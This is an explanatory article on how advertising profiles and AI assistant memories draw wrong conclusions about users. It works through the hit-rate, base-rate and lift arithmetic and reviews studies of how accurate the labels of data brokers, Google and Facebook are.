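# Wrong conclusions about users in advertising profiles and AI memory

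## How advertising profiles and assistant memories are made

A user model is everything a system has stored or concluded about one user and may use later. Advertising companies have built such models since the 1990s to choose which ads each person sees. Makers of AI assistants build them so a new conversation can draw on earlier ones. OpenAI added memory to ChatGPT in April 2024, and Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot now have it too.

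Some of the information in a user model comes directly from the user, such as a name typed into a form. The rest consists of inferred attributes, which are conclusions about the user that the user did not state. Someone who reads three articles about mortgages may be listed as a "home buyer" in an advertising database, even if that person is a journalist with no plans to move. Advertising systems and assistants infer attributes in different ways, which explains much about the mistakes they make.

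### From a page visit to an advertising label

An advertising profile usually starts with a tracker, a piece of code that a website's owner puts on a page for an advertising company. When a browser loads the page, the code makes it send the company's server the page's address, the time and an identifier. On the web, the identifier often comes from a cookie, a small file that the company left in the browser on an earlier visit. Phone apps can send a number that identifies the phone, and sites with logins can send an account name or a scrambled email address. One company's code may be on thousands of sites, so the company can record visits to all of them under the same identifier. Records of one browser's or person's activity across websites with different owners are called cross-site data.

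When a woman spends an evening looking for flights to Lisbon for her mother, the server records a dozen page views from one browser, with no mention of her mother. These page views are not yet a record of a person. If the woman logs in to the same shop on her laptop and her phone, a company that receives both logins can link the two devices. Without a login, companies have to guess, for example that two devices that use the same home connection every night probably belong to one household, and perhaps to one person.

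The company can then buy more data from a data broker, which collects information about people from sources such as loyalty cards and public registers and sells it, or labels based on it. An email or postal address links the broker's file to the browsing record. The combined profile contains the woman's flight searches, an age bracket and an estimated income, and the last two may be the broker's guesses.

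The company then labels people by interest. A simple rule might mark everyone with five visits to travel pages in a month as "travel interested". A statistical model starts with people whose interests the company already has on file, perhaps from a survey, finds browsing patterns common among them, and scores everyone else by resemblance. People who score above a cut-off get the label. The cut-off is a commercial decision, since a lower one gives the company a larger audience to sell, but usually a smaller share of that audience fits the label.

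Advertisers pay to reach a segment, a group of people who share a label. A hotel chain buys "travel interested", and a woman in that segment sees ads for Lisbon hotels for weeks. The chain gets the label but seldom the page views it was based on. Provenance, the record of which statement or event a stored conclusion came from, tends to be lost in the sale.

### From a message to a memory

The large language model (LLM) in an assistant keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. It produces each reply from the text it is given, including what the user writes. Assistant memory is an added system that saves information from one conversation and gives it to the model in later ones.

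*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how ChatGPT's original design begins with a short note. The model processes the user's message and, if something in it looks useful for later, stores a note by calling a tool named "bio". A user can trigger this by writing "remember that", but the model also writes notes unasked. Suppose the woman with the Lisbon flights asks for a gentler itinerary because her mother has a bad knee. A careful note would say that the user's mother has a bad knee, but the model could carelessly write that the user needs step-free routes.

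Notes accumulate, repeat one another and go out of date, so a second process revises them. OpenAI calls this process "dreaming". Its June 2026 announcement, *Dreaming*, describes software that runs in the background and writes a new account of the user from many conversations. The software includes details that were mentioned in passing, without being asked to remember them. It also updates entries over time, so a trip planned for July is later recorded as a trip taken in July.

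When the user makes a new request, the system selects some of this material and gives it to the model along with the request, and the model writes its reply from both. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT searches a user's history when past context is likely to improve the answer, rather than for every reply. Stored details can also change the wording of a web search, for instance by adding a dietary preference to a search for restaurants.

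Older web profiles came from behavior such as clicks and likes, as Dash and colleagues point out, whereas assistant memories come from what people disclose in private conversation. These disclosures are better evidence in one respect, because people explain themselves. The woman may well type "for my mother" in a chat, but a flight search has no field for it. Memories are also more intimate, and a mistake in them turns up inside a piece of advice, where it is harder to ignore than an ad at the edge of a page.

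### What the user said and what the system concluded

*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026), a study of how ChatGPT users react to such conclusions, illustrates the difference with a user called Alice. Alice asks an assistant to help her write a short email to her manager requesting sick leave. She has told it that she has a manager and wants sick leave, but not what her role is, how she gets on with the manager, or what is wrong with her. A language model can still make a plausible guess at each of these from its general knowledge of workplaces and how people write in them.

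Getting from the message to the guess takes two steps. The first extracts facts the user supplied, which is roughly what current products call memories. The second derives further claims from those facts. In a worked example, Monteiro and colleagues start from three facts: a user asked for help with a sick-leave note, said she could send a client handoff that night, and woke up with a fever again. Their software infers with 78% confidence that she may feel work pressure while sick. It also infers a possible ongoing health problem.

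Anyone with the transcript can check the three facts, but it can't confirm the health problem, because two colds in one winter would produce the same messages. "Possible ongoing health problem" may therefore be an over-inference, a claim about a user that goes beyond the available evidence, whether or not it is true.

The message itself contains little information about the inferred attribute, so the second hop relies on knowledge of people in general. Like the advertiser's scoring model, it takes what is usually true of people who behave in a certain way and applies it to one of them.

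Products do not always separate what a user said from what the system inferred. Microsoft's documentation for the workplace version of Copilot does list saved memories separately from details inferred from chat history. But one example of a ChatGPT memory, given by Dash and colleagues, is that the user has a fear of failure, particularly over major career decisions. The user may have written that, or the model may have inferred it from a string of anxious questions. The entry would read the same either way, so only a record of where it came from could show which happened.

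### Memory in four assistants at the end of 2026

*FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026), an audit of commercial assistants, distinguishes persistent memory, which consists of facts written to a dedicated store, from chat history, which consists of old conversations that the system can consult again. It divides persistent memory into a visible part, which the user can read, and an internal part, which may stay hidden.

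ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on plan and region. The older version of its memory keeps a list of separate notes. The newer version, which OpenAI began to roll out in June 2026, continually revises a broader summary. The summary page that users see is a high-level view that can leave out details.

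In August 2026, Anthropic changed how Claude's memory is made. The earlier system summarized conversations afterwards and refreshed the summary every 24 hours. The current one adds to a set of topics while the user is still chatting, as Anthropic announced in *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. On paid plans, Claude can separately search old chats. By default, the memory leaves out sensitive subjects such as health, religion and politics. Some items, including government ID numbers and immigration status, stay out even if the user asks Claude to remember them, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*.

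Google's Personal Intelligence feature lets Gemini combine past chats with data from any of these services the user connects: Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Photos, Search, Maps and YouTube. *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026) announced the feature in January as a test version for the United States. Before Gemini can personalize from Photos, Google requires users to identify their own face and let Photos estimate missing locations, so some of the location data Gemini receives is estimated.

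According to Microsoft, Copilot saves details and preferences from conversations as memories, and in Copilot Chat it merges related memories and updates outdated ones. The Copilot app released on August 18, 2026 has a setting for exchanging data with Microsoft's search engine Bing, its browser Edge and its news site MSN. For example, Microsoft says that after a user chats about vacation ideas, Bing and MSN can show content that fits the plans. All four companies let users limit or delete what their assistants store.

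### Chats as advertising data

The two processes have begun to merge. OpenAI started testing ads on ChatGPT's Free and Go plans in the United States on February 9, 2026, and by October 21 they were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The system chooses ads partly by the context and intent of the current conversation. Osmundson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that a custom language model interprets that intent across several turns.

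When users have ad personalization switched on, their past chats, their memories and their reactions to earlier ads can all affect which ads they see, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, although personalized ads were not initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. Clicking or hiding an ad adds nothing to memory. OpenAI keeps ads away from conversations on health and politics, and gives advertisers only totals such as views and clicks. The ad settings list the topics that the system uses for a user, which makes them a kind of ad preference manager, a page where an advertising company shows users some of the interests it has assigned to them.

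Advertisers can also use older targeting methods in ChatGPT. Cox (2026), in *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts*, reports that they can target particular users by email address, phone number or the phone's device identifier. Companies use the same identifiers to match data brokers' files.

Copilot may show ads to people without a Microsoft 365 subscription. Microsoft says generic ads depend on the latest part of the current conversation, while personalized ads might also use chat history, saved memories and other Microsoft data.

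Chat data can also reach advertising companies through ordinary trackers on an assistant's website. *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers* (Rijo, 2026) reports this result from IMDEA, a Spanish research institute. A chat title such as "Email requesting sick leave" reveals something about the user even if the rest of the chat stays private. When memories help select ads, the woman with the Lisbon flights could get ads for walking aids as well as unsuitable travel advice because of a mistaken note about step-free routes.

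### Hit rate, base rate and lift

Suppose a town has 1,000 adults, of whom 100 own a dog. The base rate, meaning the share of the whole population for whom a label is true, is 10%. A broker sells a segment called "dog owners" that contains 200 of the townspeople, and 40 of them really do own a dog. The hit rate is the share of people given a label for whom it is true, here 40 out of 200, or 20%. Lift compares the two:

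lift = hit rate ÷ base rate = 20% ÷ 10% = 2

A lift of 1 means that a segment is no more accurate than choosing people at random. This segment has a lift of 2, but four in five of the people in it don't belong there.

A pet-food company may be happy with the segment. If an ad costs one cent per person, the company spends 10 cents for each dog owner it reaches by advertising to the whole town, and 5 cents by advertising to the segment. Targeted ads could cost twice as much per person before they lost this advantage. Showing the ad to the 160 people without a dog costs only $1.60. Wrong guesses matter more for an assistant, because it talks to one person at a time, and advice on walking a dog is useless to someone who doesn't have one.

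A high hit rate can mislead too. If 900 of the 1,000 adults own a phone, a "phone owner" label that is right 90% of the time has a lift of 1, which means it is no better at finding phone owners than picking adults at random.

Many studies call the hit rate "accuracy", which is confusing because the word often means the share of all people whom a system sorts correctly. By that measure, the dog-owner segment is 78% accurate, because it sorts 780 of 1,000 people correctly: the 40 dog owners inside it and the 740 people outside it who have no dog. Labeling nobody as a dog owner would be 90% accurate, because 900 of the 1,000 people have no dog.

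### Five kinds of misgeneralization

Wrong labels often result from misgeneralization, which means applying a conclusion to a person, time or setting that the evidence does not cover. Five kinds of misgeneralization can occur in both advertising profiles and assistant memories.

Evidence about one person can end up in someone else's user model because systems link activity to an identifier, such as a cookie or an account, that a whole family may share. For example, if a teenager searches for acne cream on his father's tablet, the father may see skin-care ads for a month.

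A system can also mistake a temporary task for a lasting trait. A man asks for a vegan menu because a friend is coming to dinner, and the assistant stores a note that he is vegan. The assistant has linked the request to the right account but inferred too much from it.

Another error is to treat a group average as a fact about an individual. For example, most households on a suburban street own a car, so a broker marks every adult there as a car owner, including a tenant who has no car. This error can occur even when the broker's figure for the street is accurate, and more data about the street would not correct it.

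Some facts are true when the system stores them but become outdated. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a dinner recommendation while in Singapore, then flies home. When the user later wants takeout, the assistant still suggests places in Singapore.

Finally, a system may use a true and current fact in the wrong setting. For example, a woman who has told her assistant that she is getting divorced might ask it for a toast for her cousin's wedding and get a draft that mentions the divorce. This is over-personalization, which means using stored facts about a user when they are not relevant to the request. The memory is accurate, so there is nothing to correct, and deleting it would remove a fact the assistant could use the next time she asks about her taxes.

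One mistake can be of several kinds at once. The woman was looking for flights to Lisbon for her mother and stopped searching once she had booked, so the label "travel interested" is based on someone else's trip and a search that ended that evening.

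## Checks of advertising profiles against known facts

To measure a hit rate, researchers need to know who has been given a label and whether it is true of each of those people. Data brokers identify most people only by cookies, so an outsider can't contact them to ask. Researchers can instead work with survey companies, whose members have already given their age, gender and interests and have the company's cookie in their browsers. If a broker has labeled the same browser, researchers can compare the label with the member's own answer.

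In *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery?*, Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield (2019) used this method and a live ad campaign to test 19 data brokers and six ad-buying platforms. Their three studies covered more than 90 segments.

### Reaching men aged 25 to 54

In early 2016, the researchers and an advertising agency ran a charity campaign in Australia. They asked six buying platforms, services that buy ad space automatically for advertisers, to each show 100,000 ads to men aged 25 to 54. Each platform's staff chose the websites and the data. Nielsen, an audience-measurement company, then used its own panel and data from Facebook to check who had seen the ads.

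On average, 59% of the ads reached men in that age range, with platforms ranging from 40% to 72%. Men of that age make up about 26.5% of Australian internet users, so the average lift was 59 ÷ 26.5, or 2.2.

Whether targeting is good value depends on the price of the ad. Neumann and colleagues estimated that a thousand banner ads cost $1.67 without targeting and $4.20 with it. At hit rates of 26.5% without targeting and 59% with it, showing a banner to a thousand of the right men costs about $6.30 untargeted and $7.10 targeted. Video ads are more expensive, at $11.98 per thousand without targeting and $18.90 with it, and targeting lowers the cost of reaching a thousand of the right men from about $45 to $32.

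The campaign is weak evidence about the quality of individual profiles. A platform can reach men by buying space on football sites without knowing anything about a particular visitor. Nielsen's age and gender data are also for sale as segments, and the researchers couldn't see which data the platforms bought, so some platforms may have used the same data that Nielsen used to grade them.

In late 2016, the researchers tested the brokers without the platforms. For four weeks, they matched brokers' cookies with those of Pureprofile, a survey company, through partner websites in the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand. On average across 11 brokers, only 24.4% of the cookies labeled as men aged 25 to 54 were labeled correctly. For the "male" label alone, the average across 14 brokers was 42.3%. The table gives the averages from all three studies.

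| Label | Brokers or platforms | Hit rate | Base rate | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man aged 25–54 (buying platforms) | 6 | 59% | 26.5% | 2.23 |
| Man aged 25–54 (brokers alone) | 11 | 24.4% | 26.5% | 0.92 |
| Male | 14 | 42.3% | 50% | 0.85 |
| Aged 18–24 | 6 | 10.7% | 10% | 1.07 |
| Aged 25–34 | 9 | 25.7% | 18% | 1.43 |
| Aged 35–44 | 10 | 32.0% | 18% | 1.78 |
| Sports interested | 14 | 87.4% | 67% | 1.30 |
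| Fitness interested | 8 | 82.1% | 48% | 1.71 |
| Travel interested | 16 | 72.8% | 56% | 1.30 |

### Were the brokers really worse than chance?

Other researchers often repeat the low figures. *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) cites the study among work that found brokers' demographic labels less accurate than a coin flip. That description fits the "male" label, but a coin flip is the wrong comparison for an age band that covers a tenth of the population. *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026) cites the 24.4% figure as context for an AI system whose users rated 48.8% of its guesses completely accurate. The two percentages can't be compared without base rates.

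A lift below 1 is also a reason to doubt the test, because a broker would have to be systematically wrong to do worse than chance. More likely, the panel differed from the population. The hit rates come from Pureprofile's members, but the base rates come from general statistics. If 58% of the members in the test were women, a "male" label assigned at random would be right 42% of the time, which is almost exactly the rate the researchers found.

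The age ranges also differed for most of the combined labels. Neumann and colleagues could check only men aged 25 to 44 but compared the result with the 26.5% base rate for men aged 25 to 54. By their figures, people aged 25 to 44 make up about 36% of internet users, so men of that age make up about 18%. Against that base rate, a hit rate of 24.4% would be a lift of 1.4.

The study shows that most brokers knew very little about gender, which is about the easiest thing to guess, but it doesn't show that they were worse than chance. The best broker's "male" label was right 62.7% of the time and the worst one's 25.7%, and a buyer had no easy way to tell them apart.

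### What counts as "interested"

Interest labels look much better, with hit rates of 73% to 87%. But 67% of Australians are interested in sport anyway, so the lift of "sports interested" is:

87.4% ÷ 67% = 1.30

About 670 of every 1,000 Australians are interested in sport, compared with 874 of every 1,000 people labelled as interested in it. Choosing people by the label therefore finds about 200 more sports fans per thousand than choosing at random, but the label is still wrong about 126. Because so many Australians are interested in sport, even a perfect label would have a lift of only 1.5, meaning it would find 1.5 times as many sports fans as choosing at random.

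The definitions were also very loose. Someone counted as interested in sport if they played any sport, followed one, attended events or wanted to read about it. Someone counted as interested in travel if they wanted to travel at least once, for business or pleasure, or to read about travel. The label "travel interested" would count as correct for the woman who searched for flights to Lisbon for her mother if she had ever told the panel she wanted to take a trip.

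The base rates used different and often stricter definitions. For travel, Neumann and colleagues used the share of Australians with a passport, although far more people would like to take a trip than own a passport. For fitness, they used the share who exercise enough to benefit their health. They acknowledge that the true share for travel may be higher and call their base rates conservative, but a base rate that is too low makes the brokers look better. If 85% of the panel would have counted as interested in sport under the study's definition, the lift of the sports label would fall from 1.30 to 1.03.

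In a small extra test of fashion labels, the result depends heavily on the choice of base rate. The labels were right 31.8% of the time. About 41% of Australians had bought clothes online in the previous six months, while 4.6% read fashion magazines. The researchers used the midpoint, 22.8%, as the base rate, which gives a lift (accuracy divided by base rate) of 1.4. The lift would be 0.8 using the percentage of shoppers and 6.9 using the percentage of magazine readers.

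They also could not measure how many people the brokers missed. Brokers label people who are interested in sport but do not record who isn't, so a browser without the label may belong to someone with no interest in sport or to someone the broker knows nothing about.

### Wrong guess or wrong person?

The "male" label was right 51.4% of the time in households without children and 37.2% in households with them. Neumann and colleagues think the label was less accurate in families because they share devices. That is plausible, but mothers may also have been more likely than fathers to join the panel, which would make the label less accurate in families even without shared devices.

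The gap also varied by broker. One broker's hit rate was 66.7% for households without children and 37.6% for households with them, while the most accurate broker's was nearly the same for both, at 61.7% and 61.1%. Sharing can't explain all the errors, since the average hit rate for households without children was close to chance.

Shared computers are a related problem for the whole test. Suppose a father joins the panel on the family computer, but his daughter does most of the browsing. A broker that labels the browser "female" has made a reasonable guess about its main user, but the test counts the label as wrong. The results don't distinguish such cases from bad guesses about the panel member.

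A newer audit, Konitzer and Rothschild's *Match Rate Is Not Match Quality* (2026), directly examined how often companies link a device to the wrong person. It used data from 2019 and 2020, when both researchers worked with the polling company PredictWise. Two companies, LiveRamp and Kochava, had linked phones to people in the US voter file, which lists voters' age and gender. PredictWise had surveyed the phones' users, so the researchers could compare their answers with the voter records.

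Age bracket and gender both agreed in 21.8% of LiveRamp's links and in 23.6% of the Kochava links that the company itself had marked as matches to an individual. With five age brackets and two genders, random links would agree about 10% of the time. Some of the agreement must therefore be luck. If a is the share of links that agree, b the share of wrong links that agree by chance, and p the share of links to the right person, then:

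a = p + (1 − p) × b, so p = (a − b) ÷ (1 − b)

For Kochava's individual matches, that gives (0.236 − 0.10) ÷ 0.90, or about 15%, and for LiveRamp about 13%. Allowing for mistakes in the surveys and voter records raises the estimates to 17% and 15% if one correct link in ten shows a mismatch.

These numbers are rough. The LiveRamp figure depends on only 119 links, and agreement rose to 41% when the phone's user and the voter were in the same state. Kochava returned nearly eight voters per phone on average, so if each phone has one owner, most of those links must be wrong. A buyer who used only the best match might do better. Both companies may also have changed their methods since 2020. Still, more than three-quarters of Kochava's individual matches, which it presented as the exact person, had the wrong age bracket or gender.

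### Business buyers

Rare groups are a harder test for brokers, because an advertiser is unlikely to reach them by chance. Between September 2019 and April 2020, a large IT company in the United States bought segments of "IT decision-makers" (people who help decide what technology their employers buy) from five brokers. Two supplied lists of named people, and three supplied cookies they had labeled by statistical inference. Researchers surveyed 1,249 people from the segments and 600 random visitors to the same network of websites and apps.

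Among the random visitors, 16% had at least some responsibility for IT purchases. The share was similar in the two named lists, at 18.2% and 16.1%. It was lower in the three inferred segments, at 9.4% to 11.0%, or about 0.6 to 0.7 times the rate among random visitors.

This test has a better base rate than the 2019 study because both groups answered the same questions on the same sites. But the groups differed. More than half the people in the purchased segments were 55 or older, and many had probably retired. Nearly half of the random visitors used browsers that block the cookies the segments relied on, so the segments drew on a different set of people.

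To find the source of the errors, the researchers searched online for 1,354 people from the two named lists. They could confirm only 16% to 17% of the job titles and 22% to 26% of the locations. They also gave 100,000 of the named profiles to four companies that link such lists to people online. They then uploaded the profiles again without phone numbers or addresses, and with email addresses altered so that they should have belonged to nobody. Google and Facebook matched fewer than 1% of the altered profiles. One specialist company, which had matched 75.2% of the original profiles, still claimed to match 74.0% of the altered ones, perhaps by using names alone.

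A much simpler method worked better and didn't require guessing anyone's job. Among people who had told the publishers that they regularly read business news, 41.8% had some responsibility for IT purchases, a lift of 2.6.

### Who gets a correct profile

Errors are more common for some groups than for others. *Data Deserts and Black Boxes* (Neumann, Tucker and colleagues, 2024) used five field tests with 15 brokers to study how income and social position affect profiling. Sapiezynski (2024), a co-author, reports that people with higher incomes or homes in affluent areas were more likely to have a profile, and more likely to have a correct one. Neumann and Tucker's slides from an earlier stage of the project, which have the same title, also list education and home ownership as advantages.

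This is probably because better-off people spend more time online and own more devices, so brokers have more data about them. Race, gender and type of job often mattered too, but their effects differed by country.

The study also suggests that advertisers may not be able to fix the problem by finding a better broker. According to Sapiezynski, differences between brokers, including their methods, explained almost none of the variation in accuracy once the researchers accounted for who was being profiled. These differences did affect which people each broker could profile. The best broker in the 2019 study may therefore have done well because the people it profiled were easier to label, not because its methods were better.

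Brokers know less about people on low incomes, which gives those people some privacy, but a company that relies on a broker's profile of them is more likely to be using wrong information.

### Have brokers improved?

Most of these data are from 2016 to 2020. In an email quoted in The Record's *'Junk inferences' by data brokers are a problem for consumers*, Neumann said that in 2024 the profiles sold by many brokers were no better than those he had measured eight years earlier. The article gives no new figures, so his claim is an expert's judgment and not another test. Jordan Abbott, chief privacy officer of Acxiom, one of the largest brokers, told The Record that the company's labels are "informed guesses".

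Konitzer and Rothschild's audit appeared in November 2026, but its data are too old to show whether brokers have improved since 2020. Corpus and Koenecke note that advertising platforms publish no estimates of how accurate their own labels are, and that outside audits disagree.

### Google's much better results

Google used to show users the age and gender in their advertising profiles on a page called Ads Settings, later renamed My Ad Center. Two studies compared this information with what users said about themselves, and both found far fewer errors than the broker studies did.

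For *The Accuracy of the Demographic Inferences Shown on Google's Ad Settings* (2018), Tschantz, Egelman and colleagues asked people on the job site Mechanical Turk to copy the contents of their Ad Settings page into a survey. The paper dates the survey to October 2014 but elsewhere places the study in 2016. The survey covered 481 people, 397 of whom were signed in to a Google account. The page showed separate labels for ads on Google's own services and for Google ads on other websites.

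Later researchers often summarize the result as an accuracy of at most about 75%, but that number counts every missing label as a mistake. For ads on other websites, Google showed the right gender for 74% of signed-in users, the wrong one for 8%, and none for 18%. When it showed a gender, it was right about 90% of the time. The same calculation gives about 93% for gender on Google's own services, and 80% to 88% for age.

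*Analysis of Google Ads Settings Over Time* (Reitinger, Wen and colleagues, 2023) followed 158 signed-in users for a week in late 2022. A browser extension saved each person's Ads Settings page after every fifth page they visited. Google had the right gender for 95% of the people it labeled and the right age bracket for 89%. It labeled all four non-binary participants male or female. It also put eight of the 29 people aged 18 to 24 in an older bracket.

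Reitinger and colleagues describe their results as much higher than the earlier ones, but they left out people without a label, whereas the 75% figure includes them. If they had counted missing labels as mistakes, their figures would be about 92% for gender and 82% for age. Google seems to have become somewhat more accurate, but the bigger change is that it had a label for almost everyone. Both samples were small and came from online job sites, whose workers spend a lot of time on the web.

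### Do accounts explain the gap?

A signed-in account links a person's devices and often contains facts that an advertising profile would otherwise have to infer. *How Does Connecting Online Activities to Advertising Inferences Impact Privacy Perceptions?* (2023) notes that Google described its age, gender and language entries as information reported by users. If so, Google didn't infer many of the correct labels but took them from what people entered when they opened an account. Some of the young adults in the wrong age bracket may have entered an earlier birth year as children to open an account.

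Results from Facebook fit this explanation. For *Is Facebook's advertising data accurate enough for use in social science research?* (2022), Grow, Perrotta and colleagues bought ads for a health survey in eight countries and aimed each ad at a particular sex, age group and region. Facebook takes sex and age from what users enter, and estimates region partly from their devices and internet addresses. Among 137,224 people who clicked through and answered, Facebook's record of their sex matched their own answer 98% to 99% of the time, and its estimate of their region matched 91% to 98% of the time.

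Other labels on Facebook are much less reliable, even though its users are signed in too. Grow and colleagues cite an earlier American study in which only about 23% of the people Facebook had classified as Black said they were Black. Having an account evidently improves accuracy a lot when the user has already supplied the fact, but less when the company has to guess.

Accounts can't be the whole explanation, because Google also did fairly well with people who were signed out. Tschantz and colleagues found that, for ads on other websites, it showed a gender to only 22 of the 84 signed-out users, but was right about four times in five. Its age labels, shown to 18 people, were right only half the time. These samples are tiny, and Google later closed the page to signed-out users, which prevented a larger test. Even so, Google seems to have avoided many errors by not guessing. Advertisers still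 see an "unknown" category for gender on Google, and Corpus and Koenecke recommend that other platforms show one too, so they don't overstate what they know.

Brokers have a reason to add more labels to a person's profile, since they can then sell it more often. Arielle Garcia, a former privacy chief at a large advertising agency, told the Record that she had seen the same person listed as both a likely Republican donor and a likely Democratic donor.

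## What people say about their own advertising profiles

Researchers can check a person's age or gender against records, but no record shows who likes cricket or feels stressed. To test labels like these, they usually show people their own profiles and ask how well the labels fit. The answers depend heavily on the question. In one study, people were strongly interested in only about a quarter of the interests in their profiles. In another, two-thirds of the people whose profiles contained labels said the list was at least somewhat accurate.

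### Twenty interests per person

For *Quantity vs. Quality* (2019), Bashir, Farooq and colleagues recruited 220 people between January and May 2018, of whom 82 were students at a university in Pakistan and 138 were members of an online research panel in the United States. Participants installed a browser extension that copied their profiles from Google, Facebook and two data brokers, Oracle's BlueKai and Nielsen's eXelate. It also copied up to 100 days of their browsing and Google search history.

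The extension then picked 20 interests at random from each person's Google, Facebook and eXelate profiles, with at most 12 from any one source. For each interest, people answered the question "Are you interested in X?" on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "very". BlueKai displayed its labels as images, which the extension couldn't turn into questions during the survey, so nobody rated them.

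Participants gave a 4 or 5 to only 27% of the interests. If only a 4 or 5 counts as relevant, 86% to 91% of participants found fewer than half of their interests relevant. If a 3 also counts, 52% to 56% did, so a typical participant gave at least a 3 to slightly under half of the interests. Bashir and colleagues don't give a percentage for each of the five ratings, but their results suggest that very roughly a quarter of the interests got a 4 or 5, a fifth got a 3, and half got a 1 or 2.

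The results were similar for the three companies and the two countries. Among the Americans, 17% said they had edited their interests on Google or Facebook, but their ratings looked much like those of the Pakistani students, none of whom had edited anything. The participants were mostly young, and 65% were men, so the exact percentages may not hold for web users in general.

### Why the other 73% are not all wrong

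Many of the low ratings don't contradict what the company had recorded. "Facebook Messenger" and "Instant messaging" were among the most common Facebook interests in the study, but someone who uses Messenger every day might still rate it a 2 because she has no particular interest in it. The researchers also counted a company as an interest if Facebook had recorded a visit to its website or use of its app. PayPal was one of the most common, and a person who isn't interested in PayPal may well have used it to pay for something.

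Other low ratings do reveal mistakes. If the woman who searched for flights to Lisbon for her mother gives "Air travel" a 1, the page views are real but the conclusion about her is wrong. Her rating looks the same as the Messenger user's, so the 73% includes both wrong conclusions and accurate records of things people don't care about. It also includes all the middle ratings, which may come from people with a mild interest.

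The study has no base rate either, because Bashir and colleagues didn't ask participants to rate anyone else's interests. The labels would have a lift of only 1 if people also gave a 4 or 5 to 27% of the interests in a stranger's profile, and a lift of 3 if they did so for only 9%. The data can't show which figure is closer to the truth.

To test how well people judge their own interests, the researchers asked participants whether they had seen ads related to each interest and found them useful. Ads related to low-rated interests were generally less useful to them. This weakens an objection advertisers might raise, that people are poor judges of their interests because someone may not realize she wants a new car until she sees an ad for one. Participants also said that 49% of the ads they remembered were about interests they had rated 4 or 5, although only 27% of interests had such ratings.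 Advertisers may be good at picking out the labels that fit, or people may forget ads for things they don't care about.

### Four companies, four different profiles

The profiles varied greatly in size. The table gives the average number of interests per person and the share of a typical profile that the person's recent browsing could explain.

| Company | People with a profile | Average number of interests | Share explained by recent browsing |
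|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 208 | 524 | about 9% at most |
| BlueKai | 220 | 422 | almost none |
| Google | 213 | 42 | 30% |
| eXelate | 218 | 9 | almost none |

The companies also use different words for similar things, so one may list "Tennis" where another lists "Wimbledon". To compare the profiles, three people sorted about 68,000 labels by hand into 465 broader categories. Even then, the companies' profiles of the same person were very different. Bashir and colleagues found that only 20% of the categories in a typical Google profile also appeared in the person's BlueKai profile. For most pairs of companies, the figure was 25% or less. Facebook's list of interests was the exception and covered 59% to 76% of the categories in the other profiles, probably in part because it was so long.

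Two profiles of the same person can overlap very little and both be accurate. If one company sees a man's grocery purchases and another sees the car sites he visits, their profiles may have nothing in common. But when the overlap is small, someone who checks their Google profile learns little about what BlueKai has stored.

To see where the interests came from, the researchers looked for each company's trackers on the websites that participants had visited. They assigned each site to a category and counted how many of a person's interests matched a site where the company could have tracked that person. For Google, 30% of interests had a match. Adding Google searches raised this to 45%, but most interests still had no visible source.

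These percentages may be low because of the study's limits, not because the companies were making things up. The researchers saw only desktop browsing in Chrome, and a fifth of the participants had ten days of history or less. They also gave each website a single category, so a newspaper counted as news even if the participant read only its tennis coverage. Facebook's list of advertisers is a useful check on the method, because the researchers kept only companies whose site or app Facebook said the person had used. Browsing history explained just 9% of that list too. Unless Facebook's records were mostly wrong, the researchers must have missed many real visits, perhaps on phones.

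### Facebook users' verdicts on the whole list

A Pew Research Center survey produced much more favorable answers. For *Facebook Algorithms and Personal Data* (2019), Hitlin and Rainie surveyed a nationally representative sample of 963 American adults with Facebook accounts in September 2018. They directed participants to a page listing the categories Facebook had assigned them, then asked how accurately the list represented them and their interests. Three-quarters hadn't known the list existed.

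| Answer | All Facebook users | Users with a list |
|---|---|---|
| Very accurately | 13% | 15% |
| Somewhat accurately | 46% | 52% |
| Not very accurately | 22% | 25% |
| Not at all accurately | 5% | 6% |
| No answer | 3% | 2% |
| No list | 11% | – |

In Pew's headline figures, 59% of Facebook users found their list accurate and 27% didn't. Both are percentages of all users, including the 11% who had no list to judge. Among people with a list, 67% found it accurate and 31% didn't.

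These results are compatible with the 27% in Bashir and colleagues' study, because people can call a list "somewhat accurate" even when many of its entries don't fit. Only 15% of those with a list chose "very accurately". The two studies also seem to have used different lists. Bashir and colleagues collected "Your Interests", which had 524 entries on average, while Pew sent people to "Your categories", where most found 20 or fewer.

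Pew also asked about the political labels, from "very liberal" to "very conservative", that Facebook had assigned to 51% of its users. Of those users, 73% said the label described their views very or somewhat accurately. Moderates were the most likely to reject their label, at 36%, compared with 25% of conservatives and 20% of liberals. Facebook may have been worse at recognizing moderates, but some self-described moderates may also behave online much like committed liberals or conservatives.

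The other label was "multicultural affinity", which Facebook had assigned to 21% of users. It could be African American, Hispanic or Asian American, with no equivalent for white culture. Of the people with such a label, 57% said they belonged to the group and 39% said they didn't. Hispanic people, the largest of the three groups, make up less than 20% of American adults, so labels assigned at random would be right less than 20% of the time. The lift is therefore at least 57 ÷ 20, or nearly 3.

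Facebook, however, said the label meant that a person's activity "aligns with" a culture, not that the person was of that ethnicity. A white fan of Mexican music could correctly be labeled as having a Hispanic affinity. But even by this looser definition, 37% of the labeled people said they had no strong affinity for the group. These figures come from only 184 people, so they could easily be off by several percentage points.

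### Labels from data brokers

At the time, Facebook also let advertisers target users by labels from data brokers, but it didn't show users these labels. Venkatadri, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Auditing Offline Data Brokers via Facebook's Advertising Platform*, found a way to reveal them. They bought a separate ad for each broker label and recruited volunteers who used a browser extension that detected the ads. Facebook shows a targeted ad only to people who have the label the advertiser chose, so if the ad for a certain income bracket appeared in a volunteer's browser, that volunteer had the label. The extension then asked the volunteer how accurate the label was.

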